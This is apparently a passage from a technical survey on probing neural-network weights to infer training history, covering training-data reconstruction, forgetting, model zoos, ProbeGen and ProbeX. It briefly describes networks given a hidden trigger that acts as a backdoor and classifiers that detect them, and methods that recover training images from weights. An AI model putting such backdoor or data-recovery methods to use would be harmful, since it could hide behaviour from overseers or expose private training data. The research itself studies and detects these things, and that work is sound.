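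Some of a model's recent training history may be missing from its weights. In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) trained two copies of a network for a few steps on differently altered versions of the same images, then gave both copies the same further steps. The gap between the copies' predictions grew during the shared steps, but not when the researchers reset the optimizer's momentum before those steps. Momentum is part of the optimizer's state, which developers often leave out when they release a model.

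### Recovering training examples from weights

The sum of outer products involves every intermediate state of the network, and investigators rarely have those states. For homogeneous classifiers, a related equation involves only the final weights. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Once such a network f classifies every training example correctly, further gradient descent on a standard classification loss mostly makes the weights larger, while their direction converges.

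Under suitable assumptions, the weights settle into a direction that satisfies the optimality conditions for a particular problem, which is to find the smallest weights θ for which yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example. Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label, either 1 or −1. The quantity yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) is the example's margin. At a solution, the pull towards smaller weights must balance the constraints from the examples, which gives the stationarity condition

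θ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The gradient is taken with respect to the weights, and λᵢ is zero unless example i has the smallest margin. For a linear classifier the gradient is xᵢ, so the weights are a weighted sum of the examples closest to the decision boundary. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) used this condition to recover training images by searching for inputs that satisfy the equation for the known weights.

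Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, extended the idea to other optimizers. Each optimizer favours small weights in a different sense, and this determines how closely the right-hand side of the equation must match θ:

- With SGD (stochastic gradient descent, or gradient descent on random batches), the sum must match the direction of the whole weight vector. For a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, that direction has 999,999 independent numbers.
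- With Muon, the sum must match the strongest singular directions of each matrix, which take 1,998 numbers for a matrix of that size if the largest singular value is unique.
- With Adam, the sum must be zero except at the weights of largest absolute value, where it must have the right signs. The relative sizes of the weights do not enter the target at all.

For Adam, Habani and colleagues also prove that the condition usually gives at most one equation for each example at the smallest margin. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and its λᵢ is unknown too, so each image adds 785 unknowns but usually at most one equation. The proof covers an idealized form of Adam and this one type of recovery, and it does not guarantee privacy.

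By this count, SGD should reveal the most, but the condition holds only in the limit of long training. In the main experiments, networks trained with Muon or Adam reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ within 10,000 iterations, while those trained with SGD took a million. Habani and colleagues therefore expected Muon to reveal more than SGD in practice.

They tested this on fully connected networks trained on 500 images each. The tasks were to separate odd from even MNIST digits, separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, and distinguish all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the 30 best recovered images and their matching training images. Identical images score 1, and they count images scoring above 0.4 as recognizable.

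| Optimizer | MNIST, odd or even | CIFAR-10, vehicle or animal | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.346 | 0.229 | 0.383 |
| Adam | 0.249 | 0.138 | 0.207 |
| Muon | 0.431 | 0.551 | 0.534 |

Adding assumptions about images, such as smoothness or a valid range of pixel values, raised the best MNIST score for Muon to 0.660. Adam did not exceed 0.344 on any task. In both the two-class and ten-class tests, recognizable images came only from training examples at or near the smallest margin, meaning those closest to the boundary between classes, as the stationarity condition predicts. The method recovered only some of these examples.

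Adam's scores stayed low across network and dataset sizes, but Muon's lead over SGD varied more. When the researchers trained every network to a loss below 10⁻⁸ on 100 vehicle and animal images, SGD scored 0.623 and Muon 0.698. With 500 images, SGD scored 0.234 and Muon 0.613, but in a much narrower network their scores were nearly equal. The "Muon" networks also used SGD for their first and last layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training a whole network with Muon.

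A set of examples that satisfies the stationarity condition need not be the real training set. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent. Two examples with the same label that activate the same neurons can be merged into one. In a linear classifier, for instance, the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with λ = 1, together contribute the same vector to the weights as the single example (0.5, 0.5) with λ = 2. One example can also be split into two. If the training examples do not span the whole input space, there are infinitely many alternative sets, some arbitrarily far from the real one.

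Recovering training data from weights depends on what the investigator already knows about the data. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 points from a sphere of radius 1, then searched for those points from starting points at various distances from the centre. Every search satisfied the condition about equally well, but the results were less accurate when the starting distance didn't match the true radius. Shifting every pixel value in CIFAR-10 images by a constant the investigator didn't know made recovery fail. A search can therefore depend on a well-chosen starting point even when it makes no explicit assumptions about images.

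### Different histories with the same weights

In the 2 × 2 example, two different training histories can also produce weights that no probe could tell apart. The first run trains on dataset A's example with a learning rate of 0.1. The second replaces that example with the input (2, 4) and the target (6, 2), and lowers the learning rate to 0.025. In the second run, the input and the error signal are both twice as large, so their outer product is four times as large, but the learning rate is a quarter as large. The first step is therefore (0.2, 0.4), (−0.1, −0.2) in both runs, and every later step also matches, so the weights are identical throughout training. If the two histories are equally common, no probe can identify the right one more than half the time on average.

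Sinha and Druga (2026), in *Neural Fields Encode Adaptation Geometry*, fitted a small network to successive snapshots of a wave and tested whether a probe could identify the wave's direction from the final weights. The waves came in pairs that moved in opposite directions but ended at exactly the same shape. When every fit restarted from the same weights, the two final networks in a pair were identical bit for bit, so any probe was exactly 50% accurate. When each fit continued from the previous one, a linear probe was 68.6% accurate. The researchers reset the optimizer at every snapshot, so only the weights could carry information about earlier snapshots.

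The same problem affects attempts to prove that a model did not learn from a particular person's data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out that a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. A developer could therefore reach nearly the same weights from two datasets with no examples in common. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a full record of intermediate weights can prove that an example was absent from the training data.

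Different examples can give nearly the same gradient, but a substitute drawn from natural data is very unlikely to match the original's gradient by chance. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds the volume of possible examples whose gradients nearly match that of a given example. Under mild assumptions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the permitted difference between gradients, d is the number of values in an example, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, making ε ten times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰.

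This result makes a deliberate forgery easier to detect, but it is less reassuring for someone using a weight probe. It compares substitutes for particular examples or batches along a known training run, whereas two separate runs can follow different paths and still end with similar weights. A probe also has limited precision, so in practice it can fail to distinguish training histories whose weights differ slightly.

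### What later training overwrites

Suppose the 2 × 2 layer trains on dataset A until its error is negligible, and then on dataset B. Training on B does not change the layer's output on A, because the inputs are orthogonal. The final matrix has rows (1.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2), which give the correct output for both examples. Both datasets leave traces in the weights, but reversing the order gives the same matrix, so the weights can't be used to tell which dataset came first.

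When the inputs overlap, later training overwrites part of the earlier change. In a simplified model of gradient descent, a deviation along a given direction in the weights shrinks to (1 − ηκ)ˢ of its original size after s steps, where η is the learning rate and κ measures how strongly the later data constrain that direction. In the example, η = 0.1. Training on A halves any earlier deviation along (1, 2) at every step, since κ = 5, and does not change deviations along (2, −1), since κ = 0.

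Sinha and Druga tested this formula on networks fitted to two simulated chemical systems. After 16 controlled steps, an average of at least 99.8% of a deviation remained along the quarter of directions where the formula predicted the slowest fading. Along the quarter where it predicted the fastest fading, 25.9% remained in one system and 57.9% in the other. The formula is exact only for a linear approximation with plain gradient descent, but the networks were fitted with Adam.

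Weight decay erases old changes, even in directions that the new data do not involve. Each AdamW step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ here is the decay strength. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024) shows that this makes the weights a moving average of past updates, with the share of older updates falling towards zero. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update's direct contribution remains after 100,000 steps.

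*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) uses the same calculation to estimate when a model should have forgotten a training example. Consistent with this, *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) found that specific early batches had very little influence on a language model's final weights. Early training can still affect the weights indirectly by changing later gradients.

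Earlier stages of training can also have lasting effects. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of MNIST networks from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then received the same 50,000 updates on all ten digits. Their average accuracies ended less than 0.2 percentage points apart, but their activations still differed, with a score of 0.190 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. The score had been 0.153 after 10,000 updates, so the difference was not fading.

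Mutlu used no weight decay, and the 50,000-update test covered only five pairs. Both networks in a pair received the same test images, so their different activations mean that their weights also differed. But the order of training can be predicted only if networks trained in the same order share some feature across different starting weights, which a difference within each pair does not show.

*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) tested whether earlier training can be predicted from the weights of simple recurrent networks. Identically initialized networks first learned either task A or task B, and then all learned task C until their outputs matched. Running the final networks would therefore not have shown which task came first. With a little noise added, a classifier could identify the first task from combinations of the weights that had no effect on the loss.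 It did no better than chance with combinations that did affect the loss, because training on task C had pushed them towards the same values.

A weight probe estimates how likely each training history is, given the weights, rather than reconstructing the training run. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to how often the history produces such weights, multiplied by how common the history is. If 80 of every 100 models with a certain pattern in their weights come from history A and 20 from history B, the best answer is A, which is wrong for one model in five. Both factors in Bayes' rule come from the models used to train the probe, so a classifier fitted only to models trained with SGD or Adam would assign a Muon-trained model to one of those two optimizers, however unusual its singular values were.

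## Experiments on small networks trained from scratch

Training small networks takes less compute than any other way of building a population of models with known training histories. Ateniese and colleagues trained a classifier on the parameters of simpler models, such as hidden Markov models, to infer properties of those models' training data. In 2020, Eilertsen and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. They trained about 16,000 image classifiers and saved the weights of each one at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 snapshots.

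### Sixteen thousand image classifiers

Eilertsen and colleagues drew the training settings at random before each run. The table lists the six settings they later tried to predict from a network's complete weights, and how often a random guess among the options would be right.

| Setting | Options | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | 20% |
| Optimizer | Adam, RMSProp, SGD with momentum | 33% |
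| Activation function | ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh | 25% |
| Initialization | Constant, random normal, Glorot uniform, Glorot normal | 25% |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 25% |
| Data augmentation | Off, on | 50% |

They also drew a learning rate between 0.0002 and 0.005. Each network had convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights called filters across the image, followed by fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every value from the layer before. For 13,000 of the networks, they also drew the filter size and the number and width of the layers, which resulted in between 20,000 and 390,000 weights per network. The other 3,000 shared the fixed design with 92,868 weights.

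Eilertsen and colleagues drew each setting independently, so a probe could not use one setting as a clue to another. Among released models it often could, for instance if most developers who train on a certain kind of data also favour a certain optimizer. The researchers then weakened this independence slightly by discarding networks that had failed to learn, using a cutoff for each dataset, such as 80% accuracy on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. This left 2,638 of the 3,000 fixed-design networks and 10,483 of the others. Some combinations of settings failed more often than others, and constant initialization with sigmoid neurons was by far the worst. A sigmoid network that survived the cutoff is therefore less likely to have had constant initialization than the original draw would suggest.

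The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the complete weights of the fixed-design networks. The first was a deep network with about 10.9 million weights of its own, which slid small filters along the list of each network's 92,868 weights. The second was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. Its inputs were the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles of the weights, plus the same eight statistics for the differences between neighbouring weights. Computing these separately for each type of weight in each layer gave 480 numbers per network.

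The deep probe predicted every setting except batch size with what the researchers call "fairly high accuracy". A linear SVM on the 480 statistics came surprisingly close to it, especially for the dataset, optimizer and activation function. Batch size may be hard to predict because it mainly affects how noisy each training step is. Training also continued until validation accuracy stopped improving, so runs with small and large batches could end at similar points.

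The test networks were trained in separate runs, but their settings came from the same lists of options as those of the networks used to fit the probes. The dataset probe only had to choose among five datasets, all of which were represented in the networks it was fitted to. All the networks were small and used the same loss function, dropout and batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values in each layer to a standard range. The results therefore show that most of the settings that varied leave recognizable traces within one population of networks. The experiments did not test whether a probe fitted to these networks would identify Adam as the optimizer in a much larger network, or in one trained on unfamiliar data.

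### Where each setting left its trace

A linear SVM gives each statistic a coefficient, and the largest coefficients indicate which statistics it relied on most. When predicting the dataset, it relied most on the extreme percentiles of the differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters. Those filters act directly on pixels, and a large difference between neighbouring weights makes a filter respond to edges. The extremes therefore reflect the edges in the training images. When the researchers pooled the statistics over all layers, this connection disappeared and accuracy fell.

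The most useful statistics for predicting the optimizer came from the biases of the convolutional layers, and those for the activation function came from the running averages that batch normalization stores in the fully connected layers. In a supplementary experiment on a preliminary set of about 2,000 networks, however, Eilertsen and colleagues removed all the biases and batch-normalization values before applying their deep probes, and accuracy did not change significantly. Most of the information that the deep probes used was therefore in the filters and weight matrices.

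The researchers also trained probes on stretches of 5,000 consecutive weights, on average about 5% of a network. Each stretch began at a random position in a network of random design and had no label showing which layer it came from. The deep probes still beat guessing on most of 11 settings, which now included the size of the filters and the number of layers. Each doubling of the stretch's length raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. The probes could partly predict the filter size from fully connected weights alone, so a choice about one part of a network affects the weights elsewhere.

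Probes identified the training dataset more easily from convolutional weights than from fully connected ones. In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder that turns blocks of weights into short codes and matches the codes to examples from the training dataset. But they found the dataset signal spread evenly across the codes. The two findings are compatible because this type of encoder processes many blocks together and can carry information from one block into the code of another.

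Initialization was the easiest setting to recognize from a short stretch, probably because the four options differ in simple ways. The constant option sets every weight to 0.1 and gives all the filters in a layer the same gradient at first, which tends to keep them alike. The random normal option draws weights with a standard deviation of 1, while the two Glorot options set the standard deviation based on the layer's size. For a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs, it is √(2/192), or about 0.10, a tenth of the random normal value. With batch normalization, the overall scale of a layer's weights barely affects the loss, so training does little to correct a tenfold difference.

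Eilertsen and colleagues applied their probe to snapshots from different stages of training and tracked how this trace faded. It faded fastest in the first and last layers, which suggests that these layers move away from their starting weights soonest. The probe could still easily detect the trace even where it was weakest.

These probes may partly detect how well training went. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted each network's test accuracy from its settings, and initialization had the largest effect, followed by activation function and optimizer. Those three settings were also the easiest to recognize from the weights, in the same order. Discarding the failed networks reduces this problem, but the remaining ones still varied widely in accuracy.

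### Layer statistics and simple classifiers

Simple statistics performed well on more than one collection. StatNN, the layer-statistics method from the same year, uses only 56 numbers to describe a four-layer network, and researchers still use it as a baseline. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) note that their graph method becomes essentially the same as StatNN if it summarizes every layer before passing information between neurons.

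Layer statistics can still compete with learned encodings. In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) used nine collections of networks to predict how accurate partly trained image classifiers would become. Statistics of the weights gave the best forecasts five epochs (passes through the training data) ahead, while a learned encoding of the weights gave the best forecasts of final accuracy.

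Two other collections test whether a probe can identify the training data when the networks have the same design. Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, trained 10,000 image classifiers with 91,481 weights each. Each network learned to distinguish one of ten categories of photograph, such as churches or golf balls, from the other nine, and the probe had to identify that category. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used thousands of volunteers' home computers to train small recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. Some learned to imitate one of five simple machines with switches, and others one of 100 random automata with 16 states each.

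| Probe | Ten photo categories | Five machines | 100 automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Naive Bayes | 72% | 99% | 23% |
| Random forest | 49% | 100% | 5% |
| Neural network | 19% | 100% | 46% |

On the photo categories, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 69%, an SVM 25% and logistic regression 10%. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, scores how typical each weight is of each category and multiplies the scores together, as if the weights were independent. Kurtenbach and Shamir attribute its success to the weights actually being independent. This is doubtful, because the weights that feed one neuron change together during training. Each update to them is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs.

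Another explanation, suggested by the pattern of results, is that the networks began from different random weights. The neurons at a given position would then be unrelated from one network to the next, and the average weight at each position would be close to zero for all ten categories, leaving logistic regression almost nothing to use. The spread of the weights can still differ between categories, and the usual form of Naive Bayes for continuous data fits a separate spread for every weight and category. Over a whole layer, this is much like comparing the layer's variance, one of StatNN's statistics. The neural network could in principle learn the same comparison, but its first layer alone had 23.4 million weights to fit from about 7,000 examples.

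The 72% may also partly reflect how much each network learned. The photo classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy, but a network that always answered "no" would do almost as well, because only 9 to 10% of their training images showed the target category. On average, they detected 32% of the target images. Networks for tench, a type of fish, detected 59% of theirs, while networks for chain saws detected 7%. If networks that learned more have more widely spread weights, a probe could distinguish tench networks from chain saw networks without detecting anything specific to either category.

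Clemens largely avoided this problem by keeping a network only once its loss fell below 10⁻⁵, so all the networks performed almost perfectly. The neural network probe's better results on the 100 automata also suggest that simple methods are not always best. That probe was trained on up to 100,000 networks, and the automata were all built in the same way, so overall weight statistics probably differed less from one automaton to another.

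Clemens also trained networks on modified versions of the five machines, in which a secret sequence of three commands inverts the next three outputs. This imitates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Naive Bayes distinguished these networks from normal ones with 99 to 100% accuracy for three of the machines. For the other two, the best of six classifiers reached only 71% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The paper counts the 71% result as a success, although it is much weaker than the other three.

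All of these probes learned from thousands of labelled networks. General-purpose language models can now answer some questions about small networks from their weights without that training. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language models the weights of other networks and ten questions to answer without running those networks. One question asked which environment a small control network was trained in, and another asked what concept a fine-tuning run had taught. The models could use numerical tools, such as singular value decomposition. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 out of 1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. These averages cover several unrelated skills, and GPT-6.1-sol attempted each question only once, so they do not reliably measure how accurately the models identify training environments. *WeightBench* retrains the networks from new random seeds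 and reorders their neurons, which makes it harder for a language model to rely on memorized weights.

### Running the model with ProbeGen

For a probe that runs each model instead of reading its weights, the main design question is which inputs to use. Earlier methods adjusted each input separately until the responses were as informative as possible. ProbeGen, the method of Kahana and colleagues, produces all the inputs from one shared network:

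1. Each input has its own latent code zᵢ, a list of 32 numbers that training adjusts.
2. A shared generator G turns each code into an input, pᵢ = G(zᵢ).
3. The model f runs on every input, and ProbeGen joins the responses f(p₁) to f(pₖ) into one list.
4. A six-layer classifier C predicts the fact about the model from this list.

Training updates C, the generator G and the codes together, while the model's weights stay fixed. The error in C's prediction passes back through the model to G and the codes.

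The generator has several layers with no nonlinear functions between them, so it is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. The extra layers don't change which inputs it can produce, but they change which ones training tends to find. Earlier work found that training such deep linear networks by gradient descent favours simpler solutions. When Kahana and colleagues added nonlinear functions, the probe overfitted more and scored lower. For image models, the generator uses convolutional layers, which give the inputs some local structure, though the inputs look nothing like photographs.

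Kahana and colleagues tested ProbeGen on four benchmarks. In the digit and clothing benchmarks, each model is trained on one image, taking the coordinates of a point and returning the brightness there. The probe predicts the image's class, which researchers often call predicting the training dataset, although each dataset is a single image. Running the model at 64 points is like looking at 64 of the image's 784 pixels, so the probe is in effect classifying a partly hidden image. In the other two benchmarks, the probe ranks small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 by how well they generalize.

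The table gives results for 64 inputs. Neural Graphs appears both on its own and with the model's responses as extra information.

| Method | Digits, accuracy | Clothing, accuracy | CIFAR10-GS, Kendall's τ | CIFAR10 Wild Park, Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics (StatNN) | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs with responses | 96.7% | 73.6% | 0.938 | 0.888 |
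| Inputs learned directly | 87.3% | 78.4% | 0.933 | 0.885 |
| ProbeGen | 98.0% | 86.1% | 0.956 | 0.933 |

ProbeGen scored highest on all four. On Wild Park, adding responses raised Neural Graphs' score from 0.817 to 0.888, but the responses alone gave 0.885, so the weights added almost nothing. ProbeGen also needed fewer inputs, scoring 0.926 on Wild Park with 16, while 128 directly learned inputs gave 0.889.

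Before building ProbeGen, Kahana and colleagues replaced the directly learned inputs with random ones and trained only the classifier. They used random points for the digit and clothing tasks, and synthetic images that did not resemble real ones for the CIFAR-10 tasks. The random inputs did about as well overall as the learned ones, and the researchers concluded that inputs learned directly overfit the models used to train them. On the clothing task, 64 random points reached 83.2%, only about three percentage points below ProbeGen's 86.1%. Most of the benefit on this task therefore comes from running the model, even on random inputs.

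On the CIFAR-10 tasks, much of ProbeGen's success seems to come from measuring the classifiers' confidence. Accurate classifiers responded to its inputs by putting most of their probability on one class, while inaccurate ones spread it more evenly. A probe that received only the entropy of each response, which measures this spread, still reached 0.877 on Wild Park.

ProbeGen also requires far less computation than Neural Graphs. With 128 inputs and a batch of 64 models, it used 0.02 billion arithmetic operations on the digit task and 3.41 billion on CIFAR10-GS, while Neural Graphs used 63.40 billion and 94.56 billion. But ProbeGen needs more computation as the models get larger, because training the probe requires gradients through several complete models at once. Kahana and colleagues compare this requirement to the resources needed to train such a model, and they expect large image generators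 such as Stable Diffusion to need a different solution.

In these comparisons, running the model works better for learning what a network represents or how well it performs. The results do not extend to the settings that Eilertsen and colleagues studied, because none of the four benchmarks involves predicting the optimizer, the initialization or the batch size. The large trace left by initialization is mostly in the scale of the weights, which batch normalization hides from the outputs, so it would probably be much harder to detect by only running the model.

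### Disagreements over benchmarks

Scores from different papers are difficult to compare, even on benchmarks with the same name. Kozyra and Bronstein report that their encoder was the most accurate of the methods they compared on the digit and clothing tasks, but they omit ProbeGen, which had already scored higher on both with 128 inputs. They also list a version of Neural Graphs at 97.3% on digits. Kahana and colleagues measured 96.7 to 97.6% when Neural Graphs received the models' responses to inputs, and 92.3% when it received only the weights. Kozyra and Bronstein's comparison therefore probably mixes methods that only read the weights with one that also runs the model.

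The collections also differ in which settings they vary. Of those listed in Han and colleagues' survey, one small collection varies the activation function, learning rate, initialization and random seed. Another, with more than 1.7 million entries, also varies the optimizer, dropout rate and weight decay, but not the initialization. A probe's accuracy at predicting the learning rate depends on how many other settings vary at the same time, so scores from the two collections would not measure the same ability.

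A second complaint is that the networks are too small and too similar. Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, point out that earlier methods required every network in a collection to have the same architecture, which limits how well the methods generalize to other models. Kozyra and Bronstein similarly criticize the standard benchmarks for containing mostly small networks of one design or a narrow family. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, the methods that respect neuron permutations had, with one exception, never been applied to networks with more than tens of thousands of weights. Ettling and colleagues call for common benchmarks across the field in *Weight space learning needs to unify benchmarking!*, and Städeli and colleagues have adopted that paper's classification of tasks.

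So far, researchers have mostly responded by building new collections. Kozyra and Bronstein contributed their 1,200 vision transformers, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues released four collections of larger image models, with up to 86 million weights and a range of training settings. These address the complaint about size, but each collection has its own tasks, so comparing methods across papers is no easier. The tasks have also moved away from training history. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues test whether a probe can predict generalization and robustness, estimate how sensitive a network is to changes in its input, detect backdoors and choose which weights to remove. Only backdoor detection concerns how a model was trained, and none of the tasks involves predicting the dataset, optimizer or initialization.

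## Probing one layer of models fine-tuned from a common ancestor

Most of the small networks in these collections began from their own random weights. Many released models instead begin from one of a few pretrained models, and Horwitz and colleagues found that this makes them much easier to probe.

Researchers sort models into Model Trees. Each tree has a root, such as the language model Llama 3, and contains every model that developers fine-tuned from the root or from one of its descendants. A model has at most one parent, so the trees don't overlap. All models in a tree share an architecture, but two models with the same architecture can belong to different trees. For example, MAE and DINO use the same vision transformer design, but their developers pretrained them separately, so each is the root of its own tree. Researchers first used Model Trees to work out which model descends from which,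 but probing only requires knowing which tree a model belongs to.

### One epoch of shared training

Horwitz and colleagues tested the effect of a common ancestor using two populations of 500 small ResNet9 image classifiers each. They drew 50 classes at random from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and reserved 25 of the remaining classes for pretraining. They trained one network on the reserved classes for a single epoch to make the ancestor. All the networks in one population started from this ancestor, while each network in the other started from its own random weights. They then trained every network to distinguish 25 classes chosen at random from the 50.

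The probe was a linear classifier that used a network's weights to predict, for each of the 50 classes, whether the network had trained on that class. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier was 84.4% accurate on networks with the common ancestor and 50.2% accurate on the others.

Networks with separate starting points may still carry traces of their training classes, despite the 50.2% result. Logistic regression was also at chance on Kurtenbach and Shamir's photo classifiers, but Naive Bayes reached 72%.

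It is also unclear how much the epoch of pretraining contributed, because the related networks shared both that epoch and the random weights it started from. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that a single shared epoch may be enough to remove the unwanted variation, but separating the two effects would require a population that shared only the random weights.

The researchers then made three more ancestors in the same way and fine-tuned a population of networks from each. They added these networks to the classifier's training set and tested the classifier on networks from the original tree.

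| Networks used to fit the classifier | Accuracy on the original tree |
|---|---|
| 350 from the original tree | 84.4% |
| 700, including a second tree | 75.2% |
| 1,050, including a third tree | 68.6% |
| 1,400, including a fourth tree | 72.4% |

Adding training networks from the same tree improved the classifier, but adding networks from other trees made it worse. The small recovery in the last row could be chance, but all three mixed training sets did clearly worse than the original 350 networks alone. Fitting a separate classifier to each tree also worked better than fitting one classifier to all of them.

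### Why a common ancestor helps

The likely reason is that fine-tuning keeps the neurons in the same order. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* argues that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a model mostly keeps its parent's neuron order, which passes down through the whole tree. To trade places during training, two neurons would each have to move gradually to the other's weights. In the two-neuron network used earlier to illustrate permutation, that is a distance of about 6.8.

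Suppose that fine-tuning this network on pictures of dogs raises neuron A's first incoming weight from 1 to 1.1. A classifier can then identify which models with this ancestor were fine-tuned on dogs by checking whether the first number in the weight list exceeds 1.05. In a network that stores neuron B first, that number is near 3, so the classifier outputs "dogs" regardless of the training data.

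The starting values matter too, even when the neurons are in the same order. If neuron A's weight began at 0.7 in one network and 1.4 in another, a change of 0.1 would be hard to notice. Horwitz and colleagues treat starting weights as a separate source of nuisance variation, and they doubt that neuron order explains all the difficulty. Models in the same tree share the same starting value at each position, and later methods use this directly.

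In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that neurons keep their places during training. They trained two image classifiers independently, then reordered one network's neurons to match the other's and measured how far the error rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Reordering reduced the rise from about 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8, and the same reordering worked equally well on the partly trained networks saved throughout both runs. They also branched new runs off each network partway through training, with the data in a different order. The original reordering still matched the two families of networks when the new runs began after about the fifth epoch. This is what we would expect if neurons settle into their roles early and descendants inherit them.

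A short period of shared training could be enough to keep networks' solutions close together. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on identical batches, after slightly changing the weights of one network in each pair. Changing a single weight at the start of training made the two networks end at clearly different solutions. When the researchers made changes of the same size after only 0.5% of training, the networks ended much closer together.

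Other results from the same experiments complicate the explanation. Reordering the neurons of the separated networks did not bring them closer in this sense, so the networks probably differed in what they had learned and not just in how they stored it. Shared pretraining may therefore help partly by fixing what each neuron does. The benefit may also depend on the amount of pretraining, since fine-tuning from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining was about as unstable as training from scratch. In language models, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, so the evidence from image models may not apply to them.

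Long chains of fine-tuning are also an open question. The experiment with ResNet9 networks covered only one generation of fine-tuning, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found some model families on Hugging Face that run to nearly 40. Small changes could add up over that many generations.

### From a linear classifier to ProbeX

A linear classifier becomes very large when the models it reads are large. For a single weight matrix X, its score for class k is

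yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼₖ Xᵢⱼ,

with a separate coefficient Wᵢⱼₖ for every entry of X and every class. For a 768 × 768 matrix from a vision transformer and 100 classes, that makes 58,982,400 coefficients. For a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion and the categories in the researchers' largest test, it typically makes 1.4 billion, about twice the number of weights in Stable Diffusion itself. Horwitz and colleagues designed ProbeX to do the same job with far fewer.

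The derivation begins from the equivalence mentioned earlier between a linear classifier and hidden-layer probing with linear encoders. In this case, probing passes the 768 columns of the identity matrix through X, gives each response its own encoder that produces 100 scores, and adds up the scores. This alone doesn't reduce the number of coefficients, because the encoders contain the same 59 million as the linear classifier.

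ProbeX replaces the 768 fixed vectors with 128 learned ones, u₁ to u₁₂₈. If each response had its own encoder from 768 numbers to 128, the encoders would still need 12.6 million parameters. ProbeX splits each encoder into two matrices. A matrix V, which all the probe vectors share, first shortens every response to 128 numbers. A small matrix Mₗ, specific to probe vector l, then processes the shortened response. The sum of the results is the model's encoding e, which a final matrix T turns into class scores:

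e = Σₗ MₗVᵀXuₗ and y = Te.

For the 768 × 768 matrix and 100 classes, the parameters are as follows.

| Part | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probe vectors | 128 vectors of 768 numbers | 98,304 |
| Shared matrix V | 768 × 128 | 98,304 |
| Separate matrices Mₗ | 128 matrices of 128 × 128 | 2,097,152 |
| Output matrix T | 100 × 128 | 12,800 |
| Total | | 2,306,560 |

This is about 4% of the linear classifier's total. The number is smaller because a few numbers determine many coefficients. For example, if X is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), the one probe vector is u = (1, −1), and V has the single column v = (2, 1), then the response Xu is (−1, 4), and its dot product with v is 2. A linear classifier with coefficients (2, −2) in the first row and (1, −1) in the second gives the same result, since 2·1 − 2·2 + 1·3 − 1·(−1) = 2. Each coefficient is the product of one entry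 of v and one entry of u. For a 768 × 768 matrix, one such pair of vectors determines 589,824 coefficients with 1,536 numbers.

ProbeX combines many of these products. Horwitz and colleagues prove that, as described so far, it can represent exactly those linear classifiers whose coefficients have the form

Wᵢⱼₖ = Σₙₘₗ Tₖₙ Mₙₘₗ Vᵢₘ Uⱼₗ,

where U has the probe vectors as its columns and Mₙₘₗ is the entry of Mₗ in row n and column m. This is a Tucker decomposition, which writes a large three-way table of numbers as a small three-way table combined with one thin matrix for each dimension. Here the dimensions are the rows of X, the columns of X and the classes.

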